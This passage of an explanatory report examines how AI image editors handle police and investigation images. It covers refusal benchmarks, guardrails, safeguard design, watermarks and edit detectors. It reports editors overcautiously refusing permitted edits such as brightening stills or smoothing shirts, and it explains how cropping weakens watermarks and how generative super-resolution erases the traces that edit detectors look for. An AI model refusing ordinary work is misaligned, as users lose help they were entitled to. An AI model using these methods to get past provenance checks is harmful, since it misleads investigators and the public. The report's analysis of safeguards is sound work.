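| Neutral instruction, unsafe image | 24.2 | 22.4 | 12.0 | 0 |
| Risk-reducing instruction, unsafe image | 20.2 | 20.5 | 11.0 | 0 |
| Neutral or risk-reducing instruction, safe image on a risky theme | 10.9 | 7.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Neutral or risk-reducing instruction, ordinary photo | 3.6 | 0.7 | Not tested | Not tested |

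Gemini and GPT responded mainly to the written instruction. When the instruction was unsafe, the image made almost no difference. Gemini allowed 13.1% of these edits on safe images and 12.7% on unsafe ones, and GPT allowed 18.5% and 18.3%. GPT refused every request that used one unsafe instruction but allowed 33% of those that used another, although OpenAI's moderation tool gave both instructions the same score. Yang and colleagues suspect that the word "inappropriate" in the first instruction triggered the refusals.

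This pattern is bad for investigation images because requests that lead to a false face often sound harmless. Gemini and GPT allowed about three-quarters of neutral edits even on pictures chosen for being plainly unsafe, and a dim still of a man in a shop looks far less alarming than those pictures.

The editors also blocked about a fifth of requests for risk-reducing edits to unsafe images. Someone trying to hide a victim's face could therefore be refused because the picture is disturbing, which is the opposite of what the refusal policies intend.

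Yang and colleagues report overall wrongful refusal rates of 14.0% for Gemini and 11.5% for GPT, covering both harmless edits to safe images and risk-reducing edits to unsafe ones. On the safe images alone, the rates were 10.9% and 7.0%. They fell to 3.6% and 0.7% on 200 ordinary photos from another collection, so a picture's theme makes these editors more cautious even when nothing in it is unsafe. A safeguard for investigation images would probably also be more cautious with harmless security footage.

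Qwen's online service and its downloaded copy use the same underlying model. The downloaded copy blocked nothing, so the online service's blocking must have come from software around the model. A company can add such software without retraining its editor.

### Why sexual content was easiest

Whether the editors allowed an edit depended most on the image when the subject was sexual. Across all nine instructions, GPT allowed 60.4% of edits to safe images in that category and 14.8% of edits to unsafe ones. Gemini allowed 65.2% and 24.4%. Even Qwen's online service, which blocked little else, blocked 61.9% of requests involving unsafe sexual images.

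Yang and colleagues credit more than a decade of work on software that detects nudity. Nudity is also easier to detect because it is visible in the picture. Hate and political content depend more on context, and the editors handled them inconsistently. For example, GPT allowed 70.4% of edits to unsafe political images, while Gemini allowed 34.8%.

The category closest to investigation images is illegal activity, which includes theft, vandalism and drug use. In that category, the editors treated safe and unsafe pictures almost alike. Their success with sexual content shows that an editor can take the uploaded image into account, and a large logo on a police release is a similarly visible clue. A private still of a burglar is closer to the political images, because the image doesn't show what makes it sensitive.

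EditSafetyBench has no category for evidence, so its rates cannot show how often editors would recognise police stills. It recorded whether the editor returned a picture but not what the picture showed, so an allowed edit may have been harmless. The models it tested are no longer current. OpenAI's newer safeguards for Images 2.5 include analysing the image and instruction together, which might narrow the gap in how editors respond to unsafe and neutral wording.

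### Guardrails that follow a written policy

A *guardrail* is a separate model that checks content against a policy. Older guardrails learn a fixed list of forbidden subjects, so adding evidence images would mean collecting examples and retraining. Policy-adaptive guardrails read the rules as text each time they check a picture. A developer could write "pictures released by police to identify a suspect" into the policy and change the wording later.

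In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested their guardrail on eight subjects it had not learned as categories, including gambling, fire and cults. They gave it a written definition and four examples in words, with no new pictures. It did about as well as general models such as GPT-4o and much better than other specialised guardrails. A smaller version of SafeVision couldn't adapt this way and kept using its old categories. Most of the new subjects were things one can see, such as guns or alcohol, so the result is little evidence of how the guardrail would handle a picture that is sensitive because of an event elsewhere.

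Following a changed rule is harder for a safeguard than learning a new subject. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Gemini's editor to change only the offending part of unsafe pictures, such as turning a weapon into a camera. They labelled the near-identical pairs under five policies, from very permissive to very strict. A model trained in the ordinary way on the most permissive policy classified every picture as safe and scored zero under the other four.

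The paper's own method, SafeGuard-VL, rewards the model for correct decisions under a stated policy. On a standard test of unsafe images, it raised the overall F1 score, which balances missed violations against false alarms, from 41.7 to 72.2 out of 100. Sexual content again scored highest, at 89.0, compared with 62.0 for illegal activity. The method made little difference on the pairs with changing policies, the problem it was meant to solve. Its best version scored 49.4 there, compared with 48.7 for the general model it was built from.

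Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, got better results by training on matched cases. They trained their model to rate the same picture as less safe under a policy that blocks it than under one that allows it. They then tested guardrails on pairs of cases with the same picture but different right answers, and gave credit only when a model got both right. The table shows the results, averaged over familiar and unfamiliar policies.

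| Model | Single decisions correct | Both decisions in a pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGuard-VL (one version) | 53.4% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard (larger version) | 78.1% | 72.1% |
| People | 89.0% | Not reported |

SafeGuard-VL scored close to what a guardrail would get by always giving the same answer, which is about half of the single decisions right and none of the pairs. The new model is an advance, but under policies it hadn't trained on, it got 69.9% of single decisions right, compared with 78.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. A rule about investigation images would also be new to any guardrail at first.

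Song and colleagues also found that privacy and text within images were harder for many models than nudity or violence. A guardrail would need to handle both privacy and text to recognise a suspect's face, an agency's name or a time stamp.

Their way of labelling pictures could work well for investigation images. Three AI models first record facts about a picture, such as whether it contains a real weapon or a number plate, and a fixed rule then turns those facts into a decision. Here the facts might be "agency logo", "covered face" and "matches a known release". If the safeguard wrongly refused a request, the developer could see whether the recorded facts or the rule were wrong.

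These three guardrails check whether a picture breaks a policy. They were not built to assess edits, so on their own they would treat "brighten this" and "remove his mask" the same way. Yang and colleagues suggest combining such a guardrail with a check on what the user wants to do.

### A two-stage check

A developer could build that combination in two stages. The first would check every upload for any sign that it came from an investigation. It would compare the picture with known police releases, look for logos and time stamps, read any metadata, and scan the instruction for words like "suspect". It should flag even doubtful cases, because a flag at this stage wouldn't block anything.

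The second stage would examine only flagged requests and sort them by what the edit would do:

1. Brightening, cropping and blurring go to ordinary tools.
2. A request for visibly unreal parody goes to the generative editor.
3. Unmasking, adding a weapon or removing a person gets a refusal with a short explanation.
4. An unclear request, such as "make this clearer", gets a conventional filter and a note that the camera recorded no more detail.

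An output check would then compare any generated picture with the upload. This design fits selective refusal. Under broad refusal, the second stage would only need to identify protective edits.

Errors in the first stage do less harm when requests are sent to ordinary tools. If the safeguard mistakes a holiday photo for CCTV, the user can still brighten it. At busy times, the safeguard could search the news only for flagged uploads.

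The stages multiply each other's errors. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the first stage flags 90% of investigation images and 5% of other pictures, and that the second refuses 90% of the harmful edits it sees and 4% of the harmless ones. If the errors are independent:

harmful edits stopped = 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%

harmless edits refused on other pictures = 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.2%

harmless edits refused on investigation images = 0.90 × 0.04 = 3.6%

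The errors probably won't be independent, since a picture that confuses one stage may confuse the other. Still, the arithmetic shows that two stages suit this problem, because most people would rarely notice the safeguard and its mistakes would mainly affect people who work with real evidence, such as defence lawyers and reporters.

Checking images should add little to editing time. SafeVision takes about 0.07 seconds to label a picture and 0.3 seconds to explain its decision, while the four editors in EditSafetyBench averaged between 6 and 18 seconds per request. Determined users will get around some of these checks, but the safeguard would still apply to the many people who ask in good faith.

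### A test set for investigation images

Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind, so any claim that editors can or can't recognise investigation images is partly a guess. A useful test set would have four groups of pictures:

- *Real police releases* from many agencies, each with the copies that circulate in practice, such as screenshots, compressed versions and crops without the logo.
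- *Private footage* from doorbell and shop cameras, used with the owners' permission. Half would show crimes, and half would show deliveries, visitors and pets.
- *Lookalikes* from films, games and staged training videos.
- *Ordinary photos*, including people in carnival masks, surgical masks and scarves.

Each picture would come with matched instructions. For the petrol station still, an editor should carry out "brighten the picture" but refuse "show the face under the mask". It should carry out the second instruction on a carnival photo of a consenting friend. As in Song and colleagues' test, an editor would get credit only for handling both cases in a pair correctly, so one that refused everything or refused nothing would score zero.

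The private footage would be the hardest group to label. The owner knows whether the man at the door was a burglar, but someone who sees only the still may not. Testers should also show the stills to people and record how often they answer correctly. If people do little better than chance, developers can't expect a safeguard to tell from the same stills, and should judge those requests mainly by the edit.

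The set also has to be large enough to measure rare mistakes. Testers would need roughly 1,500 independent harmless requests to measure a wrongful refusal rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point. Nine instructions for one picture don't count as nine independent requests, because an editor that misreads the picture may get several of them wrong.

Testers should also check the returned pictures, because a count of refusals would not show whether an editor that accepted "make this clearer" applied a mild filter, which is a good result, or drew a new nose, which is a failure. Some of the releases tested should be only hours old, because people share them most then and a list or a news search is least likely to include them. For unmasking requests, staged footage with actors would be safer than real cases, because a failed test on a real case would produce another false face for a real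 suspect.

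## What wrongful refusals cost

Harmful edits to investigation images are probably a tiny share of all edits, so even an accurate check would refuse many more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose people make 10 million edits a day with one editor, and 1 in 10,000 is a harmful edit to an investigation image. (All the figures in this example are assumptions.) That gives 1,000 harmful edits and 9,999,000 harmless ones. A check that catches 90% of the harmful edits stops 900 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it blocks about 100,000 of those:

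share of refusals that are right = 900 / (900 + 99,990) = 0.9%

An error rate of 1% is a reasonable assumption, since the two main editors that Yang and colleagues tested blocked 0.7% and 3.6% of harmless edits to ordinary photos. If a developer cut the rate to 0.01%, the check would block only about 1,000 harmless edits a day, and 47% of its refusals would be right. Testers would need to run about 30,000 harmless requests without a wrongful refusal to be 95% confident that the rate was that low.

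It is easier to improve the result by also checking the type of edit. In the two-stage design described earlier, the second check refuses 90% of the flagged harmful edits and 4% of the flagged harmless ones. The last column of the table shows the number of harmless edits blocked per harmful edit stopped.

| Checks | Harmful edits stopped | Harmless edits blocked | Refusals that are right | Harmless edits blocked per harmful edit stopped |
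|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only, 1% error | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% | 111 |
| Image only, 0.01% error | 900 | 1,000 | 47% | 1.1 |
| Image (1% error), then type of edit | 810 | 4,000 | 17% | 4.9 |
| Image (0.1% error), then type of edit | 810 | 400 | 67% | 0.5 |

The second check lets 90 more harmful edits through but blocks about 96,000 fewer harmless ones. It also prevents wrongful refusals that better image recognition can't. Suppose 5,000 of the day's harmless edits are to real investigation images, such as a shop owner brightening a still. A check that looks only at the image and recognises 90% of investigation images will block 4,500 of those edits. Its error rate therefore can't fall below about 0.045%, so it can't achieve the rate in the table's second row. With the second check, the editor would block about 180 of the 5,000 edits.

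A broad refusal policy is meant to block the shop owner, so blocking him doesn't count as a wrongful refusal under that policy. He still loses as much as he would if the refusal were a mistake, so a fair comparison of policies should include his loss.

### When a refusal is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C the cost of refusing a harmless request, and H the harm that refusing a harmful one prevents. Refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and allowing has an expected cost of pH. The editor should refuse when allowing would cost more:

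pH > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (C + H)

In a hypothetical case, a user uploads a photo of a person with a scarf over the lower face and a time stamp in the corner, and asks the editor to show the whole face. The editor estimates a 30% chance that the person is a suspect in an investigation and a 70% chance that the photo is something harmless, such as a friend on a winter walk. If refusing the harmless request costs the user $1 in lost time and enjoyment, and a false accusation does $20,000 of damage to the victim and the police, then H depends on how often an invented face leads to an accusation.

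| Invented faces that lead to a false accusation | H | Refuse if p is above | Decision at p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $20 | 4.8% | Refuse |
| 1 in 10,000 | $2 | 33% | Allow, narrowly |
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.20 | 83% | Allow |

Nobody knows which row is most accurate, because nobody has counted the invented faces that harmed no one. A developer could reasonably pick the first row because the victim never agreed to the risk, or the last because people forget most of these pictures within a day.

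Only the ratio of H to C matters, so a developer can also change the answer by making refusals cheaper. If the editor explains that any face it drew would be a guess, and offers to brighten the photo instead, a wrongful refusal might cost the user only 10 cents. The threshold in the middle row would then drop from 33% to 4.8%, and the editor should refuse.

An AI image editor should almost never refuse some edits, such as blurring a bystander, even when the picture is almost certainly evidence. Blurring a bystander does almost no harm, even in a picture from a murder inquiry, while refusing could expose a witness.

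Wrongful refusals and harmful edits also hurt different people. A refused user may cancel a subscription, but a man falsely accused by strangers is probably not a customer. A developer that counted only its own losses would therefore set H too low, at least until a scandal. H is also lower if refused users get the same edit from another tool.

### Who gets blocked

Most people who would be refused want a simple edit. A doorbell camera owner may want to brighten a clip of a prowler before sending it to the police. A defence lawyer may want to enlarge the part of a still that shows her client's hands. Both can do this in an ordinary editing program, so a refusal delays them by a few minutes, or longer if it comes the night before a hearing and they don't know which program to use.

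Journalists who blur bystanders, and people who film the police, have more at stake. If the editor refuses to blur faces, a protester with only a phone might post the clip with every face visible. C then includes the danger to the people in the clip. The same protester might ask the editor to sharpen an officer's badge number. Even someone who sympathises with the cause should refuse that request, because an invented digit could lead to the wrong officer being accused. The editor could instead enlarge the badge by interpolation, which would show whether the number is readable.

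A family whose daughter has gone missing may need a picture for a poster within hours. Their best photo might show her at a party with her arm around a friend, and they may want to remove the friend. This edit removes content, and if the police have already published the photo, the editor may recognise it as an official release. The edit does no harm as long as her face stays the same, so cropping the photo or covering the friend with a plain block would work nearly as well as generating a background.

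Film-makers need fake evidence that looks real, such as a CCTV still of an actor holding a gun. They have no conventional substitute for an AI editor, because the edit must add content. A studio can pay an effects artist, but a student director may have to drop the shot or use an open-weight model. Satirists lose less under selective refusal, which allows parody that nobody could mistake for a real record.

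Users' complaints on company forums concern more ordinary pictures. On Adobe's forum, sswitze1 (2025) reported in *Your AI logic for user guidelines is highly flawed* that the company's Firefly tool had refused to smooth wrinkled shirts in family portraits, and that a competing editor made the changes. Someone replied that Firefly won't generate an image if there are children in the photo. In MrEd72's thread, *Editing tool is absolutely useless if everything I type is prohibited*, a user described the same trouble with an old photo of a mother and her two daughters. In *The guardrail restrictions are making ChatGPT’s image-generation tools almost useless*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complains that ChatGPT sometimes refuses to improve image quality and may reject an edit moments after accepting a very similar one.

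These are anecdotes from annoyed customers, and none involves a crime photo. They are still relevant to families of missing people, whose photos often show children. A lawyer or reporter who was refused would probably open another program, so companies could refuse many such users without hearing about it.

Benchmarks can also hide these losses. Yang and colleagues count an editor's refusal to brighten or crop an unsafe picture as a success, though they call this choice debatable. By that measure, an editor that refused to brighten a bloody crime scene photo for a defence lawyer would score better than one that helped her. A test for investigation images should count that refusal as an error.

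### Age progression

Forensic artists deliberately add invented detail to pictures of missing people. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit, makes *age progressions*, which estimate what a long-missing child looks like now. According to its *2025 Impact Report*, NCMEC makes them for children missing more than two years, since the last photo may no longer resemble them. It also reconstructs the faces of unidentified dead children. NCMEC's *Every Missing Child Has a Story* says a team of four artists completed 187 age progressions and 75 reconstructions in 2025.

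Selective refusal, read literally, would block age progressions, because they add content that bears on who someone is. How much a family would lose depends on whether the pictures work. NCMEC's *NBC Spotlights Cold Cases* (2025) says hundreds of children have been found because someone recognised them from an age progression, but that doesn't show how many would have been recognised from the old photo anyway. A new picture also gives the media a reason to cover an old case, which could help even if the likeness is poor.

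Experiments on age progressions are less encouraging. *Parental reference photos do not always improve the accuracy* reports that they gave no benefit over outdated photographs. Over longer spans, from age 5 to 20, people recognised the pictures less well when the artist had used a photo of a parent as a guide. Charman and Carol (2012), in *Age-progressed images may harm recognition of missing children*, found that they made recognition worse. According to HuffPost UK's *Psychologists Suggest Deep Flaws in Latest Search Strategy for Madeleine McCann*, participants saw an old photo, an age-progressed one or both, then looked for the missing child among a series of young adults. Adding the age-progressed picture reduced correct recognition and increased false recognition.

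Donato, Treglia and colleagues got better results in a small pilot, described in *Forensic age progression for missing person investigations*. A forensic anthropologist used photos of two women taken at ages 5 and 15 to show how they might look at 25. The anthropologist worked in Photoshop, not generative AI, and did not know what the women looked like as adults. At a scientific congress that both women attended, 105 people tried to pick them out.

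| Response | Subject A | Subject B |
|---|---|---|
| Named the right woman | 83 (79.1%) | 57 (54.3%) |
| Named someone else | 4 (3.8%) | 26 (24.8%) |
| Gave no answer | 18 (17.1%) | 22 (20.9%) |

Nearly a third of the viewers who gave a name for Subject B were wrong, even though a specialist had made the picture from two good photos. The viewers also knew that the right woman was somewhere at the congress. Someone who sees a poster in a supermarket doesn't know whether the right person is nearby, and a wrong answer could send the police to the wrong family.

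A chatbot also lacks the safeguards that come with professional age progression. NCMEC's *Watching Your Child Grow Up in Pictures* says the centre waits ten days before adding a new image to a poster, so that the family and the police can approve it. It also warns parents that seeing the image for the first time may be hard. Australia offers age progression free to families of long-term missing people, and the National Missing Persons Coordination Centre's *Age progression* advises them to talk to their case officer first. The Australian Federal Police say their artists don't use AI for these images.

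Where such a service exists, a refusal would do the family little harm if it included the service's contact details. Other families may have no other source of help. AMBER Advocate's *New photo technology helps find missing kids* credits an AI ageing app with helping to reunite Phillista Waithera, a girl who vanished in Nairobi in 2021, with her family two years later. This is one success, and her relatives or neighbours might have recognised her from the old photo, but it is a reason not to ban age progression everywhere.

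An editor could allow it when the user supplies a clear photo of the missing person, and return the original and the estimate side by side. This is quite different from unmasking a suspect, because nobody has to guess who the person is. But a man hunting for a partner who fled from him could claim to be a worried relative. Seeking police approval, as NCMEC does, guards against that much better than relying on a chatbot's judgment.

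Police also use AI to create pictures of what unidentified dead people may have looked like. Taproot Edmonton's *Police use of AI to create photo of dead woman 'complicated'* (2025) reports that Edmonton police made one of a woman, and Calgary police made one of a man found dead by the Bow River. An ethicist told the outlet that relatives might feel both relief and trauma on seeing the woman's picture. These requests start from images that an editor may also block as gore, so police forces would do better to arrange access in advance than to contest refusals.

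### Witness sketches and altered mugshots

In Goodyear, Arizona, police artist Mike Bonasera interviews a witness, draws a sketch by hand and then uses ChatGPT to make it look like a photo. He says he can ask for an older face or a wider chin until the witness says "that's the guy" (FOX 10 Phoenix's *Goodyear PD uses AI for suspect sketches*). Changes that once took hours now take minutes. The speed helps, but each round also shows the witness another realistic face, which they could confuse with the one they remember.

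Phoenix New Times' *Goodyear police are using AI for suspect sketches. Experts have doubts* reports that the department had released two AI suspect sketches in 2025, both with a disclaimer, and that neither had led to an arrest. The first looked a lot like an AI-made action figure of Bonasera that the department had posted a day earlier. Nathan Wessler of the civil liberties group ACLU worries about a picture with "six subtle differences" that together mislead people.

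A refusal would cost Goodyear very little, because the hand-drawn sketch already exists and is more honest about its uncertainty.

Cavasin, Biasetton and colleagues (2025), in *TeLL-Me what you can't see*, propose a more elaborate aid for police who want to consult witnesses but have only a poor or outdated mugshot. Their system works in three steps:

1. A program cleans up the mugshot. The study compared three programs for this.
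2. A model that can describe pictures in words estimates details such as age, ethnic group and hair colour.
3. An open-source image generator, PhotoMaker, draws new portraits from the photo and a text prompt with those details.

Cavasin and colleagues took photos from posters of wanted and missing people, issued by bodies such as the FBI and INTERPOL. They scored two models' descriptions of the people against the details on the posters, giving half credit for close answers such as brown hair instead of black. The models scored 84.4% and 82.8% on the original photos and between 81.6% and 85.5% on the cleaned-up ones, so the cleanup made little difference.

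Face recognition software then compared the new portraits with the originals. Portraits made only from the real mugshot matched it best. When the researchers added earlier generated portraits to the input, similarity fell and false matches rose. They tested ageing with pairs of photos of celebrities at different ages, and the software still recognised the aged faces almost always. Making people younger worked badly, especially when the target age was 15 or under, because the models gave children adult features. The system also tended to lighten the skin of people from some ethnic groups, which is a serious fault in a picture meant to help identify someone.

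No witness took part in the study. A good score means that software judged the portrait to show the same person as the photo, which is unsurprising when the generator works from that photo. *Simulation of facial growth based on longitudinal data*, a study of ageing in children's faces, argues that human viewers have to judge whether age progression works in practice, because mathematical similarity can't establish it. Cavasin and colleagues also left CCTV images for future research, so their results don't support sharpening or unmasking a suspect in a still.

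PhotoMaker is open source, so police who want to test the idea can run such a system on their own computers. A consumer editor that refuses to redraw a mugshot therefore does little to delay this research.

### Responses short of refusal

The most useful alternative to refusing is to do only the conventional part of the edit. If the Auckland police had used a plain sharpening filter on their blurry guitar photo, the result might have disappointed them, but the filter couldn't have put another brand's logo on the instrument. The user gets a result at once, and the developer doesn't have to decide whether the user is honest. This doesn't help someone who needs new content, such as a film-maker.

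An edited image should come with a short explanation of what the camera didn't record, but image models rarely provide one unprompted. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models*, gave eight models 1,050 pairs of requests, each with one possible and one impossible edit. One impossible request was to dry out the third pond from the left in a picture with a single pond. The best editor completed 68.4% of the possible edits but declined 0.4% of the impossible ones, and no model declined more than 1.7%. Most planned the edit as if the missing object were there, or changed the task without saying so.

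Telling the models they were allowed to decline helped some of them. One went from declining none of the impossible edits to declining 55.0%, but the best editor reached only 5.2%. Training on matched pairs worked much better. The model Shi and colleagues trained this way declined 93.0% of the impossible edits and wrongly declined 0.8% of the possible ones, and it completed more of the possible edits than any of the other eight models.

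That is good evidence that developers can teach an editor to detect requests it can't fulfil. But the tests used things like mazes and missing objects, not faces. Unmasking also differs slightly from what Shi and colleagues call an impossible edit, which is one that no picture would satisfy. A correct picture of a masked robber's face exists, but the editor can't determine which one it is. A developer would have to train for that case separately. An error rate of 0.8% would also mean about 80,000 wrongful refusals among 10 million edits, so the editor should apply this training only to requests that an earlier check has flagged.

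Asking users their purpose is easy, but anyone can say "it's for a film". It would be more informative to ask whether they want a brighter version of what the camera recorded or an invented scene that nobody should take for evidence. An honest user can answer that in a few seconds, and the answer determines which tool to use. Lying gains little, because neither option produces a realistic face for the suspect.

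Verified access suits people who regularly need edits that shouldn't be available to the public, such as NCMEC's artists or researchers who test unmasking. The developer can check an institution once and keep a log of its edits. Verified access works badly for a freelance reporter or a family in a crisis, who can't wait for approval and may have no institution to vouch for them. It also shouldn't let police generate invented faces, because those faces are no more accurate when an officer requests them.

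Appeals help with mistakes that the developer didn't foresee, but they are slow. The image-only check wrongly blocks about 100,000 edits a day. If users appealed 1% of those blocks, reviewers would have 1,000 appeals a day, which would take 83 hours at five minutes each. Checking the type of edit as well would cut that to just over three hours. Some users won't want a stranger to look at their evidence, so the editor should ask before sending a picture to a reviewer. A developer could also publish how many appeals succeed. UChicago CS, the University of Chicago's computer science department, describes a study that calls for more transparent moderation in generative AI tools.

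Another approach replaces the refusal with a safer picture. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SafeEditor*, trained a model that examines a newly generated image, explains in words whether it breaks a content policy, and redraws it if it does, over several rounds if needed. On prompts that sound harmful but are mostly benign, SafeEditor wrongly rejected 0.13% of safe images, while four filters that only block images rejected between 0.83% and 31.42%. In a separate test on harmful prompts, it raised the share of safe images from 85.3% to 94.4% while keeping the pictures close to what the user asked for. A rival method that rewrites prompts reached 96.9%, but its pictures matched the requests much less closely.

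Those results transfer poorly to investigation images. SafeEditor edits pictures that AI has just made, not photos that people upload, and its six categories of harm include sex and violence but not false evidence. Its low error rate also depends on Zhang and colleagues counting an image as rejected only if SafeEditor still hasn't accepted it after three rounds of editing. A safe picture that it altered needlessly and then accepted doesn't count as an error. Hardly anyone would mind that in a fantasy scene, but in a crime photo a needless change is worse than a refusal, because the user may not notice that the editor has removed a knife from the table.

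Developers can still use the idea when a user isn't trying to produce a record. If a user wants a picture of a robbery for a short story, the editor can draw a new scene with invented people instead of altering the real still.

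## Labels, watermarks and unrestricted tools

Two objections to refusal would apply even if safeguards never made a mistake. One is that labelling an edited picture as AI-made warns people well enough, so the editor can make the edit. The other is that refusing is futile because the user will switch to another tool.

### How the marks work

Pictures from OpenAI's September 2026 image models carry both provenance metadata and an invisible watermark. The metadata follows the C2PA standard, named after the industry coalition that wrote it, and works roughly like this:

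1. The editor writes a short record of which tool made or changed the picture, and when.
2. It adds a hash of the picture to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret key that only the company holds, and stores it in the file.
4. Anyone with C2PA software can check that the company signed the record and that the picture still matches the hash.

Provenance metadata is hard to fake but easy to delete, and most people who delete it do so by accident. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), uploads, resizing, screenshots and file format changes can all strip or break the metadata.

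The watermark, SynthID, comes from Google DeepMind. It sits in the pixels, so a screenshot copies it along with the picture. A much simpler watermark shows the principle. Suppose the editor makes each of N pixels slightly brighter or darker, following a secret pattern of pluses and minuses. A detector that knows the pattern adds up the pixels with those signs. In an unmarked picture the total stays near zero, because the pattern has nothing to do with the scene. In a marked one, every pixel contributes a little. The strength of the signal, in standard deviations, is:

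z = a√N / σ

Here a is the size of each change and σ is how much the pixels vary without the watermark. If a is 1 brightness level and σ is 20, a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture gives a z of about 51, which is unmistakable. A 100 by 100 crop gives 5. A 40 by 40 crop gives 2, and about one unmarked picture in 44 would score that high by chance. SynthID is more sophisticated than this, but a small crop leaves any watermark detector fewer pixels to test. Someone who crops a "sharpened" still down to the suspect's face could accidentally make the watermark undetectable.

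The table summarises what OpenAI tells users to expect.

| What happens to the picture | C2PA metadata | SynthID watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Someone passes on the original file | Stays | Stays |
| Someone uploads it to a platform | May disappear | Should stay, unless compression damages it |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Can disappear | Should stay, but may be harder to detect |
| Someone crops or compresses it heavily | May disappear when the file is converted | May become undetectable |

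These are a company's descriptions of its own product, and they don't include detection rates for images. Coverage is also incomplete, because OpenAI exempts some older models that it plans to retire from its API, the service for developers. One of them is gpt-image-1.5, which Cooper and Farid used to unmask senators.

Any C2PA software can read the metadata, but reading the watermark takes a special detector. OpenAI's public checker looks for both, but only from OpenAI's own tools, so it may find nothing in a fake face made with Grok. A blank result doesn't prove that a picture is genuine.

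A more basic problem is that the watermark doesn't show what the editor did. OpenAI warns that a signal alone doesn't show how much its tools changed a picture or whether they were editing an uploaded photo. If one user has ChatGPT brighten the still from the petrol station and another has it remove the robber's mask, the watermark gives the same result for both. People might then dismiss real evidence as AI-made. C2PA metadata can hold a fuller history, but it is more easily lost than the watermark. These limits are another reason to send brightening requests to an ordinary tool, which doesn't need to mark its output as AI-made.

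### Do platforms show the marks?

Hardly anyone runs a picture through a checker before sharing it, so most viewers depend on platforms to read the marks and display a label. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, has audited this twice. In the first audit, in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts and found that five major platforms repeatedly failed to label AI content. For the second, in March 2026, it made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* gives these results:

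| Platform | AI content labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About half |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Whether a post got a label depended on the tool that made the picture, the device used to upload it and the platform. *AI disclosure on social media*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, explains that some failures occurred because Meta AI recorded the origin of its pictures in a metadata field that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube apparently didn't read.

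The audit was also an easier test than platforms face in practice, because Indicator posted files it had just made. A false face that has been screenshotted several times has probably lost its metadata. On the other hand, OpenAI only added SynthID in May, so platforms that start checking for it could now do better. The audit did not cover X, where users got Grok to make the false faces in the Kirk, Good and Guthrie cases.

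When platforms label only some altered pictures, a missing label is also weak evidence that a picture is real. Suppose 10% of the pictures circulating about a crime are AI-altered, and that platforms never label a real photo by mistake. At LinkedIn's labelling rate, a picture without a label has a 3.5% chance of being altered. At Instagram's rate the chance is 8.7%, so a viewer learns almost nothing from the missing label. A viewer who expects fakes to carry labels may even trust an unlabelled fake more than if platforms labelled nothing.

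### What a label has to tell people

These audits counted labels but didn't test whether people heed them. The Washington County sheriff's office reposted a false face with Grok's mark clearly visible. That is only one incident, but the office handles evidence routinely, and its staff evidently didn't realize from the mark that Grok had made up details such as the nose. Participants in Pataranutaporn and colleagues' memory experiment also formed false memories despite an "AI-enhanced image" label.

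A direct test would show volunteers an altered still from a staged robbery in one of four forms: unlabelled, labelled "AI-enhanced", labelled "AI invented this face", or beside the original. Researchers would then ask whether the volunteers would share it, and whether the man in it resembles anyone in a set of photos. Detecting a fall in sharing from 20% to 15% would take about 900 people per group. Without that result I can only guess, but showing the original beside the altered picture seems most promising, because viewers can see how little the camera recorded.

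### Catching unlabelled edits later

If a picture has no mark, investigators and journalists can use software that looks for traces of editing. Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *TGIF2*, tested such software on 271,788 edited images made from 3,124 real photos with six AI models. Some of the detectors try to find the edited area, while others only judge whether AI made the picture as a whole.

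The first kind works well when a program pastes the new region back into the untouched original. On edits like these to objects, the three best detectors had average F1 scores between 0.68 and 0.87, where 1 means marking exactly the right pixels. They scored between 0.04 and 0.22 when the model had regenerated the whole picture. Editors like Kontext also regenerate everything, so their edits may be just as hard to locate, but Mareen and colleagues left testing them for future work. Retraining two of the detectors on regenerated pictures raised their scores to 0.74 and 0.78, but versions trained on one family of models mostly failed on pictures from other families.

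They then enlarged the edited pictures fourfold with Real-ESRGAN, a popular generative super-resolution program, and shrank them back to their original size. For comparison, they did the same with bicubic enlargement. The table shows five of the detectors. For the whole-picture detectors, the score is the chance that the detector rates a random AI picture as more suspicious than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

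| Detector | What it does | Before | After bicubic enlargement | After generative super-resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | Finds the edited area | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| MMFusion | Finds the edited area | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| PatchCraft | Judges the whole picture | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| B-Free | Judges the whole picture | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| SPAI-ITW | Judges the whole picture | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.83 |

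Super-resolution ruined detectors' ability to locate the edited area. It had mixed effects on detectors that judge the whole picture, and improved one of them. This matters because "make it clearer" is a common request. One person could put a gun in a suspect's hand, and a second, meaning well, could sharpen the image and erase the traces of the first edit. A whole-picture detector might still flag the image as AI-made, but it couldn't identify the gun as the edited part.

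The test used ordinary photos at least 512 pixels on each side, and compressed CCTV stills would probably be harder. It also didn't cover watermarks, so somebody still needs to check whether SynthID survives editing in another company's tool. Comparing an altered official police release with the original is easier and more reliable than using any of this software, but if a doorbell still reached the public only in its altered form, there may be nothing to compare it with.

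### What the law now requires

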